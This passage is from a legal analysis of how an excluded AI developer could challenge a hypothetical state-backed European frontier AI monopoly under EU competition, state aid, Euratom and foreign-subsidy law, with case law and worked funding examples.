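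Under the football judgment, an applicant is entitled to a fair decision but not necessarily to approval. The Court did not order UEFA to approve the Super League, and UEFA adopted written approval rules in 2022, after the dispute began. An AI regulator with excellent rules could still refuse the developer because its model was dangerous.

The judgment is also less useful against a complete ban, because nobody has a licensing power to misuse. But Weatherill notes that the same principles apply under Article 56, which protects the freedom to provide services between Member States. If a Dutch ban stopped a developer in France from selling computing services for frontier training in the Netherlands, the developer could argue that a licensing system would protect the public with less harm to trade.

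### When a public service needs a monopoly

Germany's main defence would be Article 106(2), on services of general economic interest. The leading case concerns Paul Corbeau, a businessman in Liège, who collected letters from senders' homes, delivered those addressed within the area by noon the next day, and sent the rest by ordinary post. Belgium had reserved the carriage of letters for its post office, so prosecutors charged him with breaking the monopoly.

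In *Criminal proceedings against Paul Corbeau* (1993), the Court of Justice held that a state may restrict competition, or exclude it entirely, if this is necessary for a public service. The Belgian post office had to deliver everywhere at the same price, and it would lose the money that paid for rural routes if competitors could take only the profitable city ones. But Belgium could not reserve for the post office separate services with extra features, such as collection from the sender's home, unless competition in those services would threaten the post office's finances. The Court left the Belgian judge to decide whether it would.

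The defence needs evidence. According to Lexploria's text of a 2001 judgment on Italian express deliveries, Italy could make private couriers pay postal dues to the national post office only if the money was necessary to keep the universal service on an acceptable financial footing. The post office's own express service had to pay them too.

It is less clear how thoroughly the state must rule out alternatives. Post & Parcel's *Competition issues in the postal sector* takes the strict view that a monopoly fails if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. The Court of Justice was more lenient in a 1997 case about the Dutch monopoly on electricity imports, where it said that a state does not have to prove that no other conceivable measure could work. An excluded developer should therefore propose a specific alternative and explain how it would operate.

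A court would probably accept that safe AI development can be a public service. In *Castelnou Energía, SL v European Commission* (2014), Spain had required power stations to use domestic coal to secure its electricity supply, and the General Court accepted this as a service of general economic interest. Lexxion criticises the lack of deep analysis of whether foreign supplies were at risk. The developer would do better to concede the importance of safety and contest the need for a monopoly.

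That need is weakest for research, because studying how a model reaches its answers or testing it for dangerous abilities does not normally create a more powerful model. Outside researchers might also find faults that the project missed. Germany could restrict experiments that automate AI research without giving the project control of the whole field.

Germany would have a better argument for reserving training, since competitors could undermine a pause and give thieves more targets. But a regulator could impose the same speed limits and security rules on every licensed developer. Germany would have to explain why this would not work, for example because inspectors could not detect a secret training run in time. If it had good evidence of this, I think a court would be reluctant to overrule it.

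A monopoly on sales is harder to justify, because anyone who sells a dangerous model can be required to screen customers and watch for misuse. Germany might answer, as Belgium did in defending its postal monopoly, that the project needs its commercial profits to pay for safety work. Suppose the project spends €2 billion a year on safety and earns €5 billion in profit before that expense. If competition reduced the profit to €3 billion, the project could still pay for the work without a monopoly on sales. If competition reduced it to €1 billion, Germany would have an argument, although a charge on all sellers might cover the other €1 billion.

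A court could therefore accept the monopoly for the largest training runs and reject it for everything else. The hypothetical developer would then keep its smaller models and its research, and might sell products based on the project's models. Direct public payment for the safety work would raise separate state aid questions.

### The military exception

Germany could try to avoid these arguments by treating the project as a defence programme. Article 346 TFEU lets a Member State take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, if they concern the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. The measures must not harm competition in products that are not intended for specifically military purposes.

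The exception covers products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958 and can change only unanimously. The list includes weapons, warships and military electronic equipment, but does not mention frontier AI models. Under a 2009 EU directive on defence purchases, governments should read the list broadly as technology changes, so a model built to guide missiles would probably qualify. Including a general model that banks and hospitals also use would be harder to justify.

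The Court of Justice has been strict about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Italy had bought helicopters from Agusta, an Italian manufacturer, without inviting competing bids, arguing that civilian services such as the fire brigade might one day use them for military purposes. In 2008 the Court held that possible military use did not justify this when civilian use was certain. In a 2012 case about a turntable the Finnish army wanted for electronic warfare tests, the Court held that equipment with similar civilian uses must have been specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes.

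Under those rulings, Article 346 could protect a version of a model that the project had retrained for the German army, but not the underlying general model or its sale to businesses. Germany would argue that the two are hard to separate because the army's version depends on the general model. They may be hard to separate in training, but that is not a good reason to reserve commercial sales.

The state must also prove that it needs the exception. Spain exempted arms sales from value added tax and argued that this helped it to meet its defence aims. In 1999 the Court of Justice ruled against Spain because Spain had not shown that ending the tax exemption would threaten its essential security interests. A German minister's statement that the project was vital to national security would not prove this need. Germany also could not rely only on the EU treaty provision that national security remains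 each state's sole responsibility, because the Court does not treat that provision as a general exemption from EU law.

If the project made only military products, however, the developer's position would be much weaker. The Italian company Fiocchi Munizioni complained to the Commission in 1999 about Spanish subsidies to Santa Bárbara, a state-owned arms manufacturer that competed with it for ammunition contracts. Spain relied on the military exception. Fiocchi then went to court because the Commission had not decided its complaint.

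In *Fiocchi Munizioni v Commission* (2003), the General Court ruled against Fiocchi and held that Member States have particularly wide discretion over products on the 1958 list. When a state validly relies on the exception, the ordinary competition rules do not apply, and the Commission does not have to investigate a subsidy under the normal state aid procedure. The Commission can discuss the measure with the government or take it to the Court of Justice for misusing the exception, but a competitor cannot force the Commission to do either.

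The developer should therefore challenge the products' defence classification before it complains about how the project treats competitors. It should look for civilian customers, ordinary price lists and sales staff, because these would show that Germany was using a defence label for a commercial monopoly. Germany may try to withhold some of this evidence, since Article 346 also lets a state withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

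### A monopoly created by the EU

If the European Union created the monopoly itself, Article 106(1) would not apply in the same way, because it binds Member States and not the EU's legislature. Germany, for example, could hardly be at fault for enforcing a valid EU regulation that left it no choice.

The developer would have to challenge the regulation's validity. It might argue that the monopoly disproportionately restricts the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. But the EU courts give the legislature wide discretion over complex economic and technical choices. Companies can rarely challenge EU legislation directly, since they usually have to show that it singles them out. The developer would more likely bring its challenge through a national court, which must refer the question to the Court of Justice because it cannot declare an EU law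 invalid itself.

A monopoly written into one of the EU's founding treaties is harder still to attack, because the Court of Justice cannot strike down the treaties. The best example is the Euratom Supply Agency. The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created the European Atomic Energy Community, gave the agency the first right to buy nuclear materials produced in the Member States. It also gave the agency the exclusive right to conclude contracts for supplying ores, source materials and special fissile materials (such as enriched uranium) from inside or outside the Community.

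In practice the system is less centralised. Power companies usually negotiate with suppliers themselves and send the contract to the agency, which must conclude it before it can take effect. But the agency can still use its power, as it did in the 1990s when the German power company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems planned to buy uranium from the former Soviet Union. The agency objected because it wanted to limit Europe's dependence on that source. The company challenged the agency's conditions and lost in the General Court in 1997 and the Court of Justice in 1999.

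Competition law could not have removed the agency's exclusive right, because the EU's general treaties do not override the Euratom Treaty. The Euratom Treaty also binds Member States. France signed nuclear supply contracts without the agency in the 1960s and argued that the relevant provisions had lapsed, but the Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971.

The agency is an encouraging precedent for supporters of a European AI monopoly, but unlike the project, it does not compete with its customers. It controls supply contracts and does not run power stations. A similar agency for AI could control who receives advanced chips while leaving several companies to train and sell models. It would then have no commercial reason to refuse chips to any of them.

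Founders could not get the same protection by signing an ordinary treaty with the United States, because EU law would still bind Germany and the Netherlands. Even if the EU joined the project, the Court of Justice could review whether the agreement was compatible with the EU's founding treaties. An AI monopoly would escape that review only if all 27 Member States agreed to change those treaties and ratified the change. An excluded developer would have years to lobby against the change, and would need to persuade only one Member State to reject it.

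## Challenging the public money behind the project

Germany would have to pay for the project's data centres, chips and safety work. EU state aid law limits such payments, so an excluded developer can also challenge the funding, even if the monopoly itself is lawful. The developer does not have to show that the project abused a dominant position. But the usual remedy is repayment to the state, so a developer that wins does not receive the money.

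### When public support is state aid

Public support is state aid only if it is selective, comes from a Member State's resources, and affects competition and trade between Member States. CMS Law-Now's *The new European Commission notice on the notion of State aid* (2016) explains that the company must gain an advantage it would not normally get, and the state must have decided to give it. The recipient must also carry on an economic activity, as the project would if it sold its models. The form of the support does not matter. A tax exemption, cheap land or a free loan guarantee can be aid, because the state gives up revenue or takes a risk that a private company would charge for.

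A ban on frontier training would probably not be state aid, however much it helped the project. In *PreussenElektra* (2001), the Court of Justice considered a German law that made electricity suppliers buy renewable power at minimum prices. The Court held that the law was not state aid, although it clearly favoured renewable producers, because the money came from private companies. A training ban would also enrich the project at no direct cost to the state, so the developer would have to challenge the ban under Article 106 and use state aid law against the project's funding.

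### What a private investor would have done

A government that lends on market terms gives the borrower no advantage. The courts therefore ask what a private investor would have done. The General Court's version of the test is whether such an investor "could have been prompted to make the capital contribution in question" (quoted in Flynn and Derenne, 2020).

Suppose Germany lends the project €10 billion for ten years at 2%, and a private lender would charge 7% for the same risk. The project pays €200 million a year in interest instead of €700 million, so its advantage is about €500 million a year. That adds up to €5 billion over ten years, or about €3.5 billion in present value at a discount rate of 7%. If no private lender would have made the loan on any terms, the Commission could treat the whole €10 billion as aid.

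Germany could not defend the loan on the grounds that it had borrowed the money at 2% itself. According to Lexxion's *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid*, a rational investor seeks the highest profit however cheaply it raised its funds. Germany also could not count the public benefit of safer AI as part of its return, since a private lender would not receive that benefit. It would have to make the safety argument later, when asking the Commission to approve the aid.

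The state also needs evidence from the time of the decision. In 1997 France waived a tax claim of about €889 million against its state-owned electricity company, EDF, and treated the money as new capital. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that France could rely on the private investor test even though it had used its tax powers, but only if it showed that it had made the decision as a shareholder. A profitability study written afterwards would not be enough. The Commission looked at the case again, found that France had granted aid, and in 2015 ordered EDF to repay €1.37 billion including interest. The EU courts upheld that decision.

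The same test would apply if Germany bought shares in the project. Under Forethought's plan, private companies could buy some of the equity. If they invested substantial sums at the same time as Germany, at the same price and with the same risks, that would be good evidence that Germany had paid a market price. The evidence would be weaker if the companies had invested mainly to get early access to the models, or if Germany had promised to cover their losses.

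### Paying for a public service

Germany might instead pay the project for specific safety work. The leading case on such payments, *Altmark* (2003), concerned a German bus company that received licences and subsidies to run local services. A competitor that had failed to get the licences argued that the company could not survive without public money. The Court of Justice held that a payment for a public service gives no advantage, and so is not state aid, if it meets four conditions.

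| Condition | How Germany could meet it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a clearly defined public service to perform | A law lists the tests the project must run | The law only tells the project to develop AI safely |
| The state sets the method of calculating the payment in advance, objectively and openly | Germany publishes a formula before the work starts | A ministry covers whatever deficit the project reports |
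| The payment does not exceed the cost of the service, less the revenue from it, plus a reasonable profit | The project keeps separate accounts for safety work | The payment also covers the training of commercial models |
| The state chooses the company by a tender that gives the lowest cost to the public, or bases the payment on the costs of a typical well-run company | Germany invites bids, or compares the project's costs with those of similar laboratories | Germany accepts the project's own costs |

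If the safety work costs €2 billion a year and brings in €300 million in fees, and a reasonable profit is €100 million, Germany can pay up to €1.8 billion a year under the third condition. A payment of €2.5 billion would exceed that limit by €700 million.

The fourth condition would be the hardest for an exclusive project to meet. Germany could not hold a real competition for work that only one enterprise was allowed to do. There would also be no comparable company to measure that enterprise against once the others had stopped frontier training, although their earlier accounts might help for a year or two. Germany could avoid the problem by separating the safety tests from the project and letting independent laboratories bid for them.

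A payment that fails any of the four conditions is state aid, but the Commission can still approve it under Article 106(2) as compensation for a public service. The approval rules are less strict in one respect, because the state does not have to show that the company is as efficient as a typical well-run one. The state must still notify the Commission of a payment this large before making it.

### Notification and early payment

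Under Article 108(3) TFEU, a Member State must notify the Commission of planned aid and may not pay it until the Commission approves. Small amounts and some standard categories are exempt, but support for a frontier AI project would be far too large to qualify. The Commission normally has two months for a first examination of a complete notification. If it has serious doubts, it opens a formal investigation in which competitors can comment. The Commission tries to finish this investigation within 18 months but can take longer.

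The developer can complain to the Commission if Germany pays the aid without permission. It must use the Commission's form and show that the aid may affect its interests. If it makes a reasonable case and persists, the Commission must eventually adopt a decision, which the developer can try to challenge in court. A complaint under Article 106(3) doesn't give it that opportunity.

A national court may act sooner. The German airline Lufthansa sued Frankfurt-Hahn airport, alleging that the terms the airport had given Ryanair were state aid that Germany had not notified to the Commission. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that a competitor could bring such a claim. In 2013 the Court of Justice added that once the Commission has opened a formal investigation, a national court must take the steps needed to protect competitors, which may include suspending payments or ordering provisional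 repayment. A national court may also decide whether a measure is aid, but only the Commission can decide whether the aid is acceptable.

If the Commission finds that unlawful aid is also incompatible with the internal market, it orders the state to recover the aid with compound interest, going back up to ten years. If the project had the cheap German loan for two years and repaid the advantage at the end of the third year, with interest at 4%, it would owe about €1.06 billion. Germany would also have to raise the interest rate on the loan or demand repayment.

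A later approval can greatly reduce this sum. *CELF* (2008) concerned subsidies to a French book exporter that France had not notified to the Commission. The Court of Justice held that a national court does not have to order full repayment if the Commission has since approved the aid, but must order the company to pay interest for the unlawful period. On one year's advantage of €500 million, interest at 4% would be at most about €20 million. A company that expected approval might accept that cost to start early.

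The developer can also claim damages from the state for business it lost because of the early payment. It would have to prove that a customer left because the loan let the project undercut the developer's prices, not because the project had a better model.

### Who may challenge an approval

A competitor may struggle to challenge the aid in court once the Commission has approved it. Article 263 TFEU generally requires a company to show that a decision addressed to someone else concerns it directly and individually. In *Cofaz* (1986), French fertiliser makers met that test in a case about cheap gas for their Dutch competitors. They had complained to the Commission and taken part in its investigation, and the Court of Justice accepted that the aid might significantly affect their market position.

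Greenpeace Energy, a German supplier of green electricity, sued with several other energy companies over British aid for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, arguing that the subsidised electricity would harm them. The General Court dismissed their case in 2016 because the aid did not affect them differently enough from other companies in the electricity market. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2017.

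The hypothetical developer would probably be in a stronger position if only three or four companies had sold frontier models before the project started. It should send the Commission figures on lost customers and price cuts during the investigation, because it would need the same evidence to bring a case in court. If the Commission approved the aid without a formal investigation, the developer could sue more easily, as an interested party that had lost its chance to comment. It would still have to show that the Commission should have had serious doubts about the aid.

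In a 2018 case about tax relief that benefited church schools in Italy, the Court of Justice made it easier for competitors to challenge decisions about general aid schemes. The developer could use that ruling against a subsidy programme open to many AI companies, but probably not against a grant to one project.

Member States do not have to show that a decision concerns them individually. This allowed Austria, which opposes nuclear power, to challenge the approvals of public aid for Hinkley Point C and a Hungarian nuclear plant. A developer with doubtful standing should therefore look for a government willing to bring the challenge, perhaps one whose AI companies would suffer from the project.

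### How much the Commission may approve

The broadest ground for approval is Article 107(3)(c) TFEU, which covers aid to develop an economic activity. The Hinkley Point C nuclear plant shows how much support the article can allow. Britain offered a contract that stabilised the plant's electricity price, compensation for investors if a political decision closed the plant early, and a guarantee on the operator's debt. The Commission approved all three in 2014, after Britain agreed to charge more for the guarantee and to let consumers share in unexpectedly high profits.

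Austria lost its final appeal in 2020. *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) sets out two conditions for approval. The aid must help develop an economic activity, and it must not harm trading conditions to an extent contrary to the common interest. The state does not have to prove that the activity itself serves a common European interest or that the market has failed to provide it. When weighing the harm, the Commission only has to consider effects on competition and trade, but it may not approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental law.

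Germany could therefore get approval for AI subsidies without persuading the Commission that Europe needs frontier models. Other governments' safety objections might carry little weight, as Austria's objections to nuclear power did.

But Hinkley Point C is a weaker precedent if the subsidised laboratory is the only one developing frontier models, because the plant's electricity would enter a market with many other producers. The Court also relied on each Member State's freedom under the EU treaties to choose its energy sources, and the treaties contain no similar clause for AI. If public money helped the project take the whole market for frontier models, the Commission would have much more harm to weigh.

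Germany could also use Article 107(3)(b), which allows aid for an important project of common European interest. Under the Commission's 2021 rules, at least four Member States must ordinarily take part, and all must have a genuine chance to join. The companies must contribute their own money, and the project's benefits must extend beyond those companies and the countries funding it. The aid may cover up to the whole funding gap, the amount by which the project's expected costs exceed its expected revenue in present value.

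In December 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion in aid on this ground for cloud and edge computing. Seven Member States, including Germany and the Netherlands, supported 19 companies, which committed to sharing their results more widely. An exclusive project would have difficulty meeting that condition, because it could publish safety research and train outside engineers but would want to keep its model weights and training methods secret. Germany and the Netherlands are the only EU founders in Forethought's plan, so they would need either two more Member States to join or a good reason for having fewer than four.

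### Paks II and the untendered contract

Hungary wanted two new reactors at its Paks nuclear power station. Under an agreement with Russia, it gave the construction contract to a Russian company without inviting other bids. Russia offered a credit facility of €10 billion and Hungary was to add €2.5 billion. The state-owned company MVM Paks II would receive the reactors free of charge. The Commission approved the aid in March 2017.

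Austria challenged that decision as well, and this time it won. *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission's decision to approve aid* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the Commission should have checked whether the direct award complied with EU procurement law. Construction was part of the aid, and Hungary could not achieve the aid's purpose without the contract. An open tender might also have changed the cost and design of the reactors, and therefore the size of the advantage. The Commission had said the award was lawful, citing an earlier investigation it had closed, but had not given its reasons.

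The judgment required the Commission to examine the aid again, more than eight years after approving it, but did not decide whether Hungary's contract was illegal. An AI project in the same position would have spent much of the money by then, and its investors would face a possible recovery order.

Forethought's plan carries a similar risk because its members would vote on which laboratory gets the development contract. If Germany paid for a data centre and the project handed construction and training to that laboratory, the Commission would have to ask whether procurement law allowed the award. Germany might rely on an exception for work that only one company can do, but that argument would be weak if three laboratories could have done the work and the founders preferred one.

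The ruling could also help the developer challenge the monopoly. The Commission must consider breaches of other EU rules if they arise from the funded activity, the aid or its purpose, or anything inextricably linked to them. If Germany could not carry out the funding plan without giving the project an exclusive right, the developer could argue that the Commission must check whether that right complies with Article 106 before approving the money. Germany would reply that a public laboratory does not need a monopoly, but that position might be hard to defend if it had just argued the opposite in another court.

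The Hungarian scheme still fell under state aid law even though the money came from Russia, because Hungary borrowed the money and decided how to use it. If the United States lent Germany €10 billion for the project's German data centre and Germany passed the money on, the developer could likewise treat it as German aid.

### Money that the Union controls

Article 107 does not apply if an EU institution chooses the recipient and pays it from the EU budget, because no Member State has granted an advantage. The test is who controls the money, so EU regional funds become state resources when a national government can decide which company receives them.

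The exemption is open to criticism, because a subsidy can harm competitors just as much whoever pays it. But Article 107 exists to stop Member States from outspending each other to support their own companies, and the Union has less reason to favour one country's firms. EU spending rules also require fair selection. A company that loses an EU tender can challenge the award in the General Court, usually within two months and ten days.

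The EU's AI gigafactories show how a project could be designed around this rule. These are very large computing centres for training and running AI models. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership between the EU and participating countries, already oversees 19 smaller AI factories. In May 2025, EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories State of Play & Way Forward* (2025) still listed clarifying the state aid rules as a task before the official call.

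Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the Union can pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, or commit to buying computing time of the same value. One or more participating states must at least match that sum. The consortium that builds the gigafactory pays for everything else, including the running costs.

The call for bids uses public purchases to support the EU's AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the consortium must finance the centre first, but knows that public customers will provide part of its revenue. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, doubts that this will free Europe from American technology companies, which may become the gigafactories' largest private customers.

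EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the bids into two classes:

| | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capacity at first, in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity when complete | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Union payment in the first phase, or 17% of equipment cost if lower | €100 million | €200 million |

The EU has up to €1 billion available for the first phase. Another €4 billion is only an estimate, because it depends on its budget that starts in 2028.

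The states' matching money is harder to keep outside state aid law because it comes from national budgets, so the designers tried to ensure that nobody could attribute the choice of recipient to a Member State. EuroHPC JU explained in its FAQ that states must commit their money before the call opens and "will not have any role in the evaluation and selection process". A state that offered money only for a gigafactory within a single country would gain some control over which consortia it financed, and the state aid rules could then apply.

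States also lose this protection for any amount they pay above the Union's share, which must comply with state aid law under the tender rules. If the Union paid €200 million for computing time at a large gigafactory in Germany, and Germany paid €500 million, the extra €300 million would need a separate justification. Germany could show that it had paid a market price for computing time it needed, or ask the Commission for approval.

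The separation is incomplete because Member States hold half the votes on the governing board that approves the winning consortia, and each state supports a site on its own territory. A losing bidder could argue that the states still choose where their money goes. That argument would probably fail against any one state, because independent experts evaluate the bids and no government can choose a winner alone.

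Competitors would have stronger grounds to challenge how a state allocates the computing time it has bought than to challenge the purchase itself. Each state can decide who uses its time. If Germany gave all of its time to one laboratory free of charge, it would be giving away a state resource, and a competitor could challenge the gift even if the purchase was lawful.

The call had progressed slowly by December 2026. Agence Europe reported that 18 Member States had joined the procurement agreement, including Germany but not the Netherlands. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the deadline had moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium gigafactories to 4 February 2027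 so that states could finish their budgets, but kept the 3 December deadline for large ones. No court has had to test the funding design because there are no winners yet.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) envisages up to seven gigafactories serving many users, and the scheme does not stop companies from training models elsewhere, so it is not an exclusive project. But the sponsors of an exclusive project could copy its funding method. If the Union chose the laboratory and the states only matched its payments, the developer would have little prospect of a state aid claim and would have to challenge the Union's own decision.

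### Subsidies from outside the EU

US Treasury money is not state aid, but the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation may apply if the recipient does business in the EU. The regulation, in application since July 2023, covers financial contributions from a non-EU government that benefit one or more particular companies and distort the EU's internal market.

A financial contribution can include giving a company an exclusive right without adequate payment. If the American government gave a private consortium the sole right to train frontier models and charged nothing for it, the developer could argue that the right itself was a foreign subsidy. The consortium would answer that the government had never charged anyone for training models and so had given up no revenue. Because this objection is serious, the developer should also identify any grants, cheap loans and tax breaks the consortium received.

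Companies must notify the Commission of some deals and wait for clearance. This applies to a merger, acquisition or joint venture if the target, one of the merging companies or the joint venture itself is established in the EU and has EU turnover of at least €500 million, and the companies involved have together received more than €50 million from non-EU governments in the previous three years. A bidder for a public contract worth at least €250 million must also notify if it has received at least €4 million from any one non-EU country over the same period. The money received includes payment for ordinary sales to foreign governments, even at market prices, so a large AI laboratory with American defence contracts could easily exceed the €50 million and €4 million thresholds.

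If AGI Corp, the company in Bostrom's model, tried to buy the hypothetical developer, it would probably have to notify the Commission, provided that the developer has an EU subsidiary. The developer's $800 million of EU sales is well above the turnover threshold at recent exchange rates. If AGI Corp instead bought a promising Paris start-up with €20 million in sales, it would have to notify only if the Commission asked.

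The Commission can ask companies to notify a smaller deal before closing if it suspects they received foreign subsidies in the previous three years. It can also investigate any other market situation on its own initiative, for instance if a subsidised project sold models in Europe below cost. It can demand information, inspect offices and order interim measures.

Guidelines published on 9 January 2026 explain how the Commission uses these powers. According to White & Case's *The FSR Guidelines are out* (2026), they cover distortion, the balancing of good and bad effects, and requests to notify smaller deals. To find a distortion, the Commission asks whether the subsidy could improve the company's competitive position in the EU and whether it actually or potentially harms competition there. A large training grant could meet both tests even if the company spent it all in Texas, because the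 company could sell the resulting model in Europe.

The project would then rely on its benefits, including safety. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Foreign Subsidies Regulation Guidelines* explains that the Commission weighs the severity of the distortion and considers whether the benefits are possible without it. The developer should concentrate on the second question. An American grant for safety research might pass, while a grant that paid for discounts to European banks would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

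Mondaq reports that the Commission will not call in a deal if it can be sufficiently certain that the foreign subsidies totalled no more than €4 million over three years. Subsidies to a frontier laboratory would rarely fall within that limit.

The possible remedies could help an excluded developer more than repayment alone. The Commission can require a subsidised company to give others fair access to its infrastructure, license its technology, publish research results or sell assets. In November 2025 it allowed ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, to buy the German chemicals company Covestro on conditions that included making some of Covestro's sustainability patents available to other companies. A similar condition might give the developer access to the project's models in Europe, but it could not lift an American ban on training.

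However, the developer cannot force the Commission to act. Anyone may send it information, but the regulation gives a competitor no right to a decision on a complaint. According to Sidley's *European Commission Signals Targeted Procedural Simplification of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026), the Commission had received about 272 merger notifications by July 2026 but had opened only two in-depth investigations on its own initiative. One of these concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Guidelines on the Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026). Investigating a project that the American government considered vital would be a much harder political decision.

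The Commission concluded in July 2026 that the regulation was "fit for purpose", and Baker McKenzie's *Foreign Subsidies Regulation here to stay largely unchanged* (2026) notes that the Commission's report did not change the notification thresholds. But Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU's First FSR Review* (2026) says the Commission planned to propose higher merger thresholds in the autumn and adopt them in 2027. More of AGI Corp's purchases might then avoid automatic review, and a developer that wanted one examined would have to alert the Commission before the deal closed.
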